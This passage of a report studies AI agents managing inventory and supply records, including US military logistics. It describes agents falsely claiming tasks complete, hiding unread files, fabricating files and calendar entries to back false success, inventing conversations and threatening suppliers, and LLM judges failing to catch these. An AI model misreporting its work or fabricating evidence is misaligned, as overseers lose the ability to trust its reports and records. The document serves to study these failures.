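| Model advised by the formula | 0.538 | 0.385 |

When deliveries were unpredictable, the model advised by the formula scored two and a half times as high as the formula alone. Feeding the model's estimates to the formula helped much less, because the formula still made the final calculation and counted the lost orders.

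In one example, involving an H&M strap top, the formula counted 936 tops in transit by the tenth period and recommended ordering none. Gemini identified three orders that were at least four periods old and had never arrived. Without them, it could count on only 390 tops, and customers wanted about 230 per period, so it ordered 210 despite the recommendation.

Gemini could change the order but not the record, so the other 546 tops stayed in the in-transit figure. The formula would count them again in the next period, and the model would have to discount them again. Each period began with a new call to the model, which received the current figures and any short notes it had saved. An agent at an Army warehouse could similarly order extra alternators while the old due-in stayed open. The shelf would fill up, but the shortage would come back if the agent later stopped adjusting its orders.

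### Other reasons for the high scores

The models' instructions warned that orders might never arrive and that the formula could not detect this, and told the models to look for overdue shipments. The results therefore don't show how often a model would have identified the problem unprompted.

Gemini may also have gained from ordering a lot in general, because extra stock gives some protection against lost orders even if the agent never detects one. Across the benchmark, when Gemini worked alone, it had stock left over in about 75 percent of periods, whether leftover stock was cheap or expensive to hold. The formula had stock left over in 47 to 60 percent of periods, depending on the holding cost.

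The H&M results for unpredictable deliveries fit this explanation. When the profit on a sale was 19 times the cost of holding an item for one period, Gemini alone scored 0.623 and the formula 0.250. When the two amounts were equal, Gemini scored 0.001 and the formula 0.152. Generous ordering is a good policy for parts that keep helicopters flying, because running out of them usually does more harm than holding extras, but a poor one for bulky goods when trucks and warehouse space are scarce, as they were in Kuwait in 2003.

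The strap top results show that Gemini sometimes identified lost orders, so generous ordering can't be the whole explanation. The scores don't show how much each factor contributed. To separate them, researchers would have to count the lost orders Gemini wrote off and the late ones it wrote off by mistake.

Scores also varied by model. On the same H&M problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored below the formula at two of the three cost levels. At the third, where running out of stock was most expensive, it scored 0.275, compared with 0.250 for the formula. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.622 at that level, almost the same as Gemini.

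When deliveries were reliable and every order took exactly four periods to arrive, Gemini alone generally did worse than the formula. In one group of problems, with steady demand and expensive storage, Gemini scored 0.015 and the formula scored 0.519. Baek and colleagues report that language models can have difficulty tracking goods in transit and sometimes mistake random variation in demand for a real change. A warehouse that replaced its formula with an agent might therefore catch some lost orders but handle ordinary ones worse. Showing Gemini the formula's recommendation reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

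### Sixty-nine people and a pair of trousers

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment with 69 people, who each played up to three ordering games. In one version of the game, players saw the formula's recommendation and chose the order. In another, they also saw the model's recommendation and its reasons. In a third, the model placed the orders, and players could send it written guidance every four periods.

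Players who saw the model's advice and made the final choice did best, with an average score of 0.534. Players with only the formula's advice scored 0.466, and those who could only send guidance scored 0.464. The model and the formula, working without a person, scored 0.482 on the same games. People therefore improved on the model when they made the final choice on each order, but not when they could only send it guidance.

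In one game, about trousers, each order had a 75 percent chance of arriving after one period and otherwise never arrived. The model did not always detect the losses, and it sometimes followed the formula's recommendation, which still counted the missing trousers as in transit. In the later periods, players who made the final decision ordered more than the model recommended. Some players who could only send guidance also identified the fault, and one told the model that "in-transit inventory is inaccurate".

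The trousers game is weaker evidence than the overall result. Baek and colleagues estimated how much people working with the model gained over the better of the person or the model alone. In this game the gain averaged 0.022, too small to distinguish from chance. The players' larger orders show that they reacted to the missing goods, but the profits don't clearly show that they increased their orders by the right amount.

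Models can therefore notice that goods never came, but not reliably. The same is probably true of people, though the players made some of their mistakes in different places from the model. Neither the players nor the model could telephone the carrier or walk to the loading dock, so their only sign that an order was missing was that it had not arrived.

### Treating a delivery date as a delivery

In an earlier experiment, agents made the opposite error and acted as if goods had arrived when they had not. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the AI testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered goods from suppliers by email. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, moved the goods from storage into the machine.

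Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days because the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived.

Several models failed in the same way. After placing an order, an agent received a confirmation email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods could arrive later in the day, and when they did, the second agent found nothing in storage and reported errors. The first agent could have recovered by checking again in the afternoon or waiting for the email that announced the delivery.

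In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The worst run with OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. That agent later stopped calling its tools correctly and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the reverse mistake, treating goods that were already in storage as undelivered. It had checked the storage room once, before the delivery came, and never checked again. It then accused the supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

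In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered without help after declaring the business a failure. Hundreds of messages later, it went back to an old delivery email and found that the email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods had arrived after that attempt. The agent tried again and made some sales.

These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in 2026. The runs are still useful because they show how the error happens. The emails were accurate, but the agents drew the wrong conclusion from them. A clerk could make the same mistake with a shipping notice, but in the simulation the mistake was obvious at once because the storage room was empty.

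### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to have an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and asked people at Andon Labs to restock the shop.

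On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No one by that name worked there, and the conversation had never happened. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

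Anthropic could not fully explain the episode and did not report that the invented conversation led to a false stock entry. However, Claudius's own notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had not taken place. Agents that run for weeks rely on such notes because the full history is too long for the model to process at once. An invented phone call with a warehouse could enter an agent's notes in the same way, and the agent might later cite it as grounds for posting a receipt. The note would be the auditor's only record of the call, whereas an auditor could find and reread the real messages that the Vending-Bench agents misread.

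Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase of the experiment with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The company gave Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, software for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a web browser let it look up prices and delivery information. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

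Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions required it to check both before replying, and it quoted higher, more realistic prices and longer, more realistic waits. A similar rule could require an agent to find a count or a signature before posting a receipt, although Anthropic did not test this.

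A second agent, acting as Claudius's chief executive, was less useful. It cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Asking a second copy of an agent to approve a receipt may therefore add little, just as scanning a label's barcode adds little after reading its radio tag.

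People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic published no comparison of the agent's stock records with physical counts, so the better profits don't show that the records became more accurate.

### Whether current models still make these mistakes

The newest experiment, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), simulates one agent running 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It bases customer demand on a real vending company's sales records. Suppliers promise delivery to the warehouse in three days, and the agent then pays 35 yuan for each machine that staff visit on a given day.

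Shi and colleagues ran each of five current models three times. They compared the models with fixed rules that set stock targets from recent demand and allow for delivery times and outstanding orders.

| Agent | Average final cash and stock, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Fixed rules | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
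| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Current models are more stable than those of early 2025. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules in every run, while the other four models lost to them every time.

Some agents still planned to use stock that was not there. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with 49 allocations of goods. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse did not have enough of the requested products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but those were mostly the wrong ones, and an order was still in transit. After the rejection, the agent ended the day and waited for the delivery.

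This resembles the Vending-Bench failure, but the cause may be different. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the agent not checking each product's stock, and they don't say that it mistook the order in transit for a delivery. The agent also recovered by waiting, which the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent failed to do.

GLM-5.3-Flash repeated an error after correcting it. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and then the same correction. A supervisor who saw only the correction on day 163 would have thought the agent had learned from its mistake.

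Other machines stood empty although the warehouse had products for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty on about 25 percent of machine-days, counting each machine once per day, and Kimi K3 had a similar problem. The aviation units in 1991 also had parts in the theatre but not where the helicopters were. The AutoVend agents, though, could look up exactly what the warehouse held and order its delivery, so poor planning explains more of their failure than poor records do.

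These examples show that current agents can still act on stock they don't have, but not how often, because Shi and colleagues chose them to illustrate types of failure. AutoVend also gives agents fewer chances to make the older mistakes, since its daily report lists arrivals and delayed orders and it has no setting in which a share of orders never arrives. It therefore can't show whether the newest models detect lost orders better than Gemini 3 Flash did.

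### What a simulated shop leaves out

InventoryBench is a simulation in which arrival records are always correct. If it reports that 30 pairs of trousers have arrived, the agent can rely on having them in stock. In a real supply depot, someone may have posted the delivery under the wrong document number, packed the wrong item or stolen a box, so the agent would have to judge whether the arrival record was right as well as how much to order.

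It is also easier to know when to give up on a simulated order. In InventoryBench's unpredictable setting, an order that hasn't arrived after three periods never will. The model isn't told this limit, but it can learn it from earlier deliveries. A military shipment that is two months late might be lost at sea or stuck behind other containers in a port. If the 40 missing alternators are only delayed, and an agent writes them off and orders 40 more, the warehouse will have 40 too many when both deliveries arrive.

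*AIM-Bench* (2025) tested language models as inventory managers with uncertain demand, uncertain delivery times and unpredictable trading partners. The results were disappointing on the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand produce larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. The models tested are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

Profit is a poor measure of success for a depot. A vending machine that runs out of one drink can sell another, but a truck that needs an alternator can't run until the depot supplies one. A depot also has to decide which unit gets the last part, and people may die if it chooses wrongly. The shop results are still relevant, but an agent's ranking in AutoVend may not predict its ranking in a warehouse.

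The most important difference between these simulations and a real supply system is who records the arrival of goods. In the simulations, the software updates the stock when goods arrive, and the agent can't post a receipt. If the agent tries to use goods that aren't in stock, the simulator blocks the action. In a real supply system, an agent with permission to post receipts could record the 40 missing alternators as stock on hand, and the overdue order would disappear from the records.

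A closer test would keep two sets of figures, one for the goods and one for the records. The agent would see only the records, shipping notices, carrier emails and scans, some of them wrong. It could post receipts and pay for someone to count the shelf. Researchers could measure how often it recorded goods as received when they had not arrived, and how often it paid for a count before deciding.

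## Experiments with AI agents that declare a task complete

In the simulated shops, only the software could record a delivery. In other experiments, the agent decides when its work is finished and tells a person or fills in a status field. Researchers can then detect false claims of success by comparing the agent's report with the state of the system.

### Customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this comparison for 9,876 runs of a public test called tau2-bench. In each run, an agent helps a simulated customer change a flight, return a purchase or fix a phone. When the conversation ends, software compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task requires. The eight models were GPT-5.2, GLM-5, the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.5, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3, and two versions of Qwen.

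The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases claiming completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases admitting failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. In 616 runs the agent only claimed completion, and Advani counted these as false successes. In 753 the agent only admitted failure, and in the other 361 the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample of 200.

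| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column is the more useful one for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. For retail it comes from:

895 failures × 47% ≈ 421 false successes

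421 ÷ 4,029 runs ≈ 10%

A supervisor who reads "your return has been processed" needs to know how often such claims are false. If all 3,134 successful retail runs also ended with a claim of completion, about 421 of 3,555 claims were false, or roughly one in eight.

Some of these agents had probably done part of the work. If a customer wanted to return two items and the agent returned only one, the task counted as a failure, although the closing message may have been true of the returned item. Advani's labels don't separate that case from one in which the agent never entered a return.

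False successes made up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures but 79 percent of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the Qwen runs, that reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

### A field that always said "success"

Advani also studied agents that report through a database field, which is closer to how a supply system works. These agents did tasks from AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and automatic tests check whether the apps contain the right changes. The published runs used four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) in four agent designs, where the design is the software around the model that determines how it plans, acts and stops.

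Two of the four designs never wrote "fail" in the outcome field. They wrote "success" 2,602 times, whatever the outcome, and left the field empty in the 2,078 runs that stopped partway. "Success" therefore showed that the agent had reached the end of its procedure, but not whether the procedure had worked. If such an agent closed 100 work orders and 30 of the trucks still wouldn't start, all 100 orders would be marked "complete", and a manager could not use the field to find the 30.

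Advani left those two designs out of the main analysis, because their status field contained no judgment to assess. The other two sometimes wrote "fail". They filled in the field in 1,879 failed runs and wrote "success" in 1,425 of them, or 76 percent. That figure leaves out the runs in which they succeeded. Counting those as well, the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times:

1,425 ÷ 2,014 ≈ 71%

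About 71 percent of the "success" entries were wrong, while all 454 "fail" entries were right. The models are too old for that rate to be a guide to agents in 2026. The problem with the first two designs could persist with newer models, though, because a better model doesn't help if the surrounding software accepts only one answer.

### When the customer can check

In the telecom tasks, only 15 of the 442 failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can operate the phone and see whether it works, so an agent that wrongly claims to have fixed it may be corrected by the customer right away. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records.

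Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the test and differs from the other domains in more than one way. For instance, agents may hand more telecom customers to human staff, and the phrase lists classify these handoffs as honest failures.

Some further evidence comes from a version of the telecom tasks with no simulated customer. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) report in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that with some models as many as 63 of the 114 tasks ended unsolved. In one run, the agent declared the task done when the connection had reached 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. These results fit Advani's explanation but don't confirm it, because an agent can leave a task unsolved without declaring it done.

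If the explanation is right, it matters who is present when an agent closes a record. A mechanic who has to start the engine before the agent can close the work order plays the same role as the telecom customer. When an agent posts receipts overnight, nobody is there to contradict it until someone checks the shelf.

### Language models as checkers

Companies often have a second language model read the record of an agent's run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

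No judge scored above 0.64 on the customer-service runs under any of several sets of instructions. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not raise the best score. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion. The AppWorld agents wrote no closing message, so the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures using only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps. The best score on those runs was 0.54, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing.

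A simple statistical program based on words and pairs of words did better, scoring about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not been trained on. Advani also reports that when each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. That comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The scores of 0.64 and 0.83 don't have this problem.

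The program is useful for choosing which runs a person should check first. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 100, of which about 50 would be false successes and 50 false alarms, and it would miss about 20 false successes. But a program trained on airline conversations scored below 0.70 on retail ones, and one trained on retail conversations scored only slightly better on airline ones, so a warehouse would have to label some of its own runs before relying on such a program.

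### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of those that Advani tested. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. They asked each agent to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to explain what it had covered. Nothing was broken, and the model could process all the files at once.

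Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the unopened files. Together, these two groups made up between 59 percent (Claude Opus 5) and 96 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) of a model's incomplete reviews.

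Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. In another experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to share the work among helper agents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap at least 83 percent of the time.

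A language model also judged the reports in this experiment, but the task was easier than the one given to Advani's judges. The model had to compare each report with a list, taken from the agent's action log, of the files the agent had and had not opened. Smyth and colleagues used only five review tasks and made them demanding on purpose, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for office work in general.

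Wang and colleagues studied reports made during a task as well as at the end by having agents label each message to the customer. The label said whether the agent was still preparing, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 chose the right label more than 90 percent of the time before acting, less than 12 percent of the time mid-task, and nearly 90 percent of the time after finishing. Most of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage the agent had already passed.

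The newest models made a different mistake: they described finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, but in only 48 percent of cases after the task was complete. (Its score would have been zero if a formatting fault had been counted.) Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. In a supply system, this error would leave a due-in open after the goods had arrived, which is easier to notice than a false receipt.

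Agents may be less cautious about reporting completion when the work passes to someone else. In a separate set of scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of cases in which agents reported the task complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine model setups, although the task was no closer to completion. Because both changes were made together, the increase can't be attributed to the handover alone. Such handovers are common in military supply. An agent at a depot could release an alternator to a carrier, whose own system is responsible for delivery, and then report the order complete.

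### When the record agrees with the claim

All these experiments depend on something the agent cannot change, such as a fixed answer key or a log of its actions. In a supply system, however, the agent may have permission to write the entry that a checker would consult.

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents ERP-Bench, a test of purchasing and manufacturing work built in Odoo, a widely used business system. In its 300 tasks, agents fill customer orders from existing stock, new purchases or new production. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three models from Chinese developers followed every rule in 25.9 percent of the trials and found the cheapest or otherwise best plan in 17.4 percent. The errors included missed deadlines and broken supplier rules.

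Rana and Ivanov grade only the final state of the database, which they define as "the source of truth". The hard tasks average 123 checks each, covering quantities, deadlines, invoices and the links between orders. None of these checks can reveal that a bin is empty, because stock exists only as a figure in the database. Rana and Ivanov explicitly exclude tasks that need evidence from outside the system.

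In a hypothetical receiving task, a shipping notice lists ten alternators and the expected final state is ten in stock, but the truck carried only eight. An agent that copies the notice and posts ten passes the test, while an agent that has someone count the boxes and posts eight fails. An auditor using Advani's method would also miss the first agent's error, because the agent's claim matches the database. Checking for agents that changed nothing in the system, a common sign of false success in AppWorld, would not catch the error either, because this agent made an entry.

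Agents have already produced records that support their own mistaken claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent booking flights said it could see the reservation details without capturing the page to check. It then created two real calendar events that the traveller could open, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

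Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to download and analyse documents that the agents had no means of downloading, some of which didn't exist. Several models wrote a file, saved it as though it were the download, and reported success. Anyone who only checked whether the file was in the folder would have accepted it. Guo and colleagues knew the files were false because they had provided no download tool. Similarly, a storekeeper can know that a recorded delivery is false because no truck came, a fact the database doesn't contain.

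### Tests against physical results

No published test seems to score an agent's stock entries against a count of real goods, although companies or armed forces may have run one privately. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply benchmark, gives its agents the correct stock figure every week. The agents have to work out whether a supplier is failing or a port is congested. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 detected 84 to 88 percent of such problems, but two of the four then ordered so badly that a simple rule that ignored all the warning signs would have cost less.

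Requiring an agent to measure its work before reporting can help a great deal when the work is digital. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) describes agents that design parts in engineering software. In 22 of 156 attempts, agents working in a single step declared a part finished although it failed at least one check. When they could use tools and had to measure the part before making a claim, the number fell to 5, and the share of correct designs rose from 64 to 78 percent. Measuring works here because the agent's task is to produce the computer model itself. A warehouse agent that checked its work by looking up the stock balance would get back the number it had just entered.

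Experiments with robots are closer to the warehouse problem. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks in which they controlled robot arms, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. Most of the testing was in simulation, but 650 runs used a real robot. The agents saw the scene through cameras and decided for themselves when they had finished. In the simulated tasks, a separate program used the recorded movements to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and the agents never saw the result.

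Bai and colleagues found that the agents frequently declared success despite failures they could have observed. Checking each action did not solve the problem, because a series of successful actions can still leave the task unfinished. A warehouse robot might confirm that it had gripped and placed every box it handled and still leave two boxes on the truck. The robot tasks did not include stock records, so they don't show whether an agent that found eight boxes would enter eight when the shipping notice said ten.

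## AI agents in US military logistics, and a false receipt traced step by step

US military staff already use AI to search supply records and repair manuals, and the Army is building tools to help soldiers order parts. Some older software changes records without a person's approval. An agent's permissions largely determine how much harm a misread message can do, because other people and programs act on whatever the agent posts.

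### Tools that read records

On 4 July 2026, the Army's Combined Arms Support Command launched Ask Chief, a chatbot that answers questions about supplies, repairs and readiness. Vohra, Roland and Lovato write in *New Sustainment Readiness and Maintenance AI Expert* that it runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 and takes data from GCSS-Army, the Army's unit supply system, and several other sources. A commander can ask which open work orders are keeping vehicles out of action and get recommendations for improving readiness. All the functions the paper lists either read records or recommend actions. But if GCSS-Army wrongly lists an alternator as in stock, Ask Chief will repeat the error.

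The chatbot on the GCSS-Army help desk has the narrower job of explaining how to use the system. Deegan counts more than 6,800 interactions in the first half of 2026 with it and similar chatbots for two other Army systems.

The Defense Logistics Agency uses AI agents in customer service and in its IT operations. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*, the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, says customers mostly call to ask where their package is. Help-desk staff may have to search 24 or 25 systems to find out. In the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts describes a virtual assistant linked to a portal where customers can check or cancel their orders. Canceling an order changes a record, but the customer makes that decision.

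The agency also wants its staff to see the stock in all its warehouses on one screen, down to the individual bin. Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, reports that agents could run in the background and flag items that need attention. The screen would show what the record lists for each bin, so a false receipt would appear with an exact bin number, which might make it more convincing.

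Staff can also build agents on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for generative AI. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that logisticians could use the platform's version of ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. Both uses produce a draft, which affects the supply record only if someone copies it in. That agent total doesn't show how many agents deal with supplies or can change a supply record.

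Units have reason to want such agents, which could save time for a supply sergeant with a stack of unposted receipts. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a Pentagon team built an agent that cut a reporting task for World Cup security staff from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

### Tools that help order parts

The Army was testing AI-Assisted Maintenance in October 2026. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reports that soldiers use the program to look up repair instructions and record faults, which their supervisors vet. Supply clerks can see current stock and combined lists of maintenance requests, and they order the parts through GCSS-Army. So the program helps soldiers draft fault reports, while people approve the repairs and place the orders.

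In early versions, developers gave the model a manual and let it answer questions, and it made up many of the answers. They reduced the problem by having it find passages in the digitised manuals, which now number between 200 and 250, and base its answers directly on them. This works for questions the manuals already answer, but they don't record whether a box reached the parts room this morning.

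In March 2026, Army Materiel Command was developing CheckMate, an app that would guide soldiers through vehicle inspections and use AI to help them diagnose faults. At the conference Grant covered, the command's supply chain director said a soldier would "eventually" be able to order the part from the same device, but gave no launch date for the app. CheckMate would then create requisitions, although Grant doesn't say whether a supervisor would approve them first. Its AI feature may be the program that Lawrence describes, since both are called AI-assisted maintenance.

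Quartermaster AI is a proof of concept that Accenture Federal Services, a contractor, built outside GenAI.mil to show what agents could do. Google Public Sector's *From backlogs to battle-ready*, a sponsored article, says four agents check a parts order, then approve it, reject it, propose an alternative or send it to a person. Validation takes less than three minutes, compared with 45 minutes to 24 hours or more by hand. The article gives no error rate for the automatic approvals.

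A wrong order is expensive, but it is easier to catch than a false receipt. Someone will eventually open the box and find a part that doesn't fit the truck, whereas with a false receipt there is no delivery to inspect.

### Software that changes records

The Defense Logistics Agency has used unattended software for years. *Pentagon's logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021) reports that the agency had bots in 109 of its processes, 86 of which needed no human interaction. One bot created sales orders for equipment that the agency had failed to bill for. Within about three months, staff used it to bill more than $1.5 million.

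These bots follow written rules, and the agency's Weapons Support branch tests them before use on cases that should succeed and cases that should fail. Skelton (2026), in *Bot boost*, reports that the branch's bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours:

18,000 hours ÷ 75,000 records = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes per record

The bots' tasks include retrieving proof of delivery, which saves a clerk a search. But a carrier's proof of delivery may name a hub instead of the unit. Skelton doesn't describe the bots posting receipts.

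Konkel reported in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (September 2026) that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously. Some of these may be the older, rule-following kind of bot, and the total doesn't show which ones can change a stock balance.

Roberts has said that the agency prefers deterministic tools for logistics. These always give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The agency considered tools such as ChatGPT but decided that its main logistics work needed something more accurate and predictable. In Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), Roberts says deterministic models give "a high degree of confidence" in their output. In February 2026, he told another audience that AI should help people make decisions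 rather than make them (Mahoney, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, 2026). But he has also called agentic AI "probably our holy grail", so the preference may not last.

Predictable software can still make false records about goods. A program with the rule "when the status is delivered, post a receipt" would post a false receipt every time a pallet stopped at a hub, but an auditor could read the rule, see the mistake and find every affected entry. If a language model treated delivery to the hub as delivery to the unit in only some cases, the auditor would have to examine its decisions one by one.

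Automation also leaves fewer people who might notice an error. The agency's software places about 10,000 contract orders a day, and Roberts wants fewer of them held for a person to fix. Some of those holds waste time, but in others the person fixing the order may notice that the stock figure behind it makes no sense.

The announcements and interviews about these tools describe no case of an agent wrongly closing a supply or maintenance record. Most come from the organisations promoting the tools, which would be unlikely to publicise such a case.

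### Forty alternators at the wrong address

The following example is invented. An Army warehouse overseas reorders alternators when its inventory position falls to 10. Its shelf is empty and 40 alternators are due in. It owes one of them to a motor pool, where a truck is waiting for it:

0 on hand + 40 due in − 1 owed to the motor pool = 39

The supplier releases the 40 alternators to a carrier on day 0. On day 20 the pallet reaches the theatre hub, 200 miles from the warehouse, and the movement record correctly changes to "delivered". An AI agent assigned to keep receipts up to date finds that status beside the order's document number and posts a receipt for 40 alternators at the warehouse.

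| | On the shelf | Recorded on hand | Recorded due in | Owed to the motor pool | Inventory position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the receipt | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| After the receipt | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 39 |

The recorded stock is now 40 too high, but the inventory position hasn't changed, so the ordering software doesn't react.

The receipt also means that nobody looks for the pallet. The warehouse's system sends an acknowledgment, and the supplier treats the order as complete. If the order had stayed open, the warehouse would have had to report on day 29 that nothing had come, and the supplier would have asked about it on day 34 if it had heard nothing. At the hub, the pallet's label has torn, and staff have put the pallet aside until someone asks for it.

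On day 21 the truck's work order changes from "awaiting parts" to "parts on hand". The mechanics are busy, so they schedule the repair for day 41. A planner sees the new status, assigns the truck to a supply run on day 42 and returns a borrowed truck to another unit. If the commander checks with a chatbot that reads GCSS-Army, the chatbot will also say that the alternator is in stock.

On day 41, the mechanic asks for the alternator and the storekeeper finds the shelf empty. The unit has lost three weeks in which it could have traced the pallet, and it will be one truck short the next morning.

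#### The order that nobody places

The damage would be worse if a thief had taken the pallet from the hub. If the order had still been open, the warehouse would have reported the loss, and staff could have written off the due-in. The position would then have fallen to 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the software would have ordered more. After the false receipt, the position stays at 39, far above the reorder point of 10, because the warehouse has no alternators to issue and the recorded stock therefore doesn't fall.

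Motor pools often need alternators, so someone will probably discover the error within weeks. A part that a unit needs twice a year could be missing for six months before anyone notices. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) quotes Roberts saying that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver. For those parts, the six months would be added to the normal wait.

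#### Correcting the record

The storekeeper can easily make things worse on day 41 with the obvious correction, changing the stock count from 40 to zero. Because the due-in is already closed, the position drops to −1. If the warehouse normally orders up to 40, the software orders 41 more while the first 40 are still at the hub. The false receipt thus ends up causing a duplicate order, three weeks late.

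Reversing the receipt is better because it reopens the due-in, returns the position to 39 and gives someone a reason to look for the pallet. The warehouse also has to report the discrepancy to the supplier, which still has an acknowledgment of receipt.

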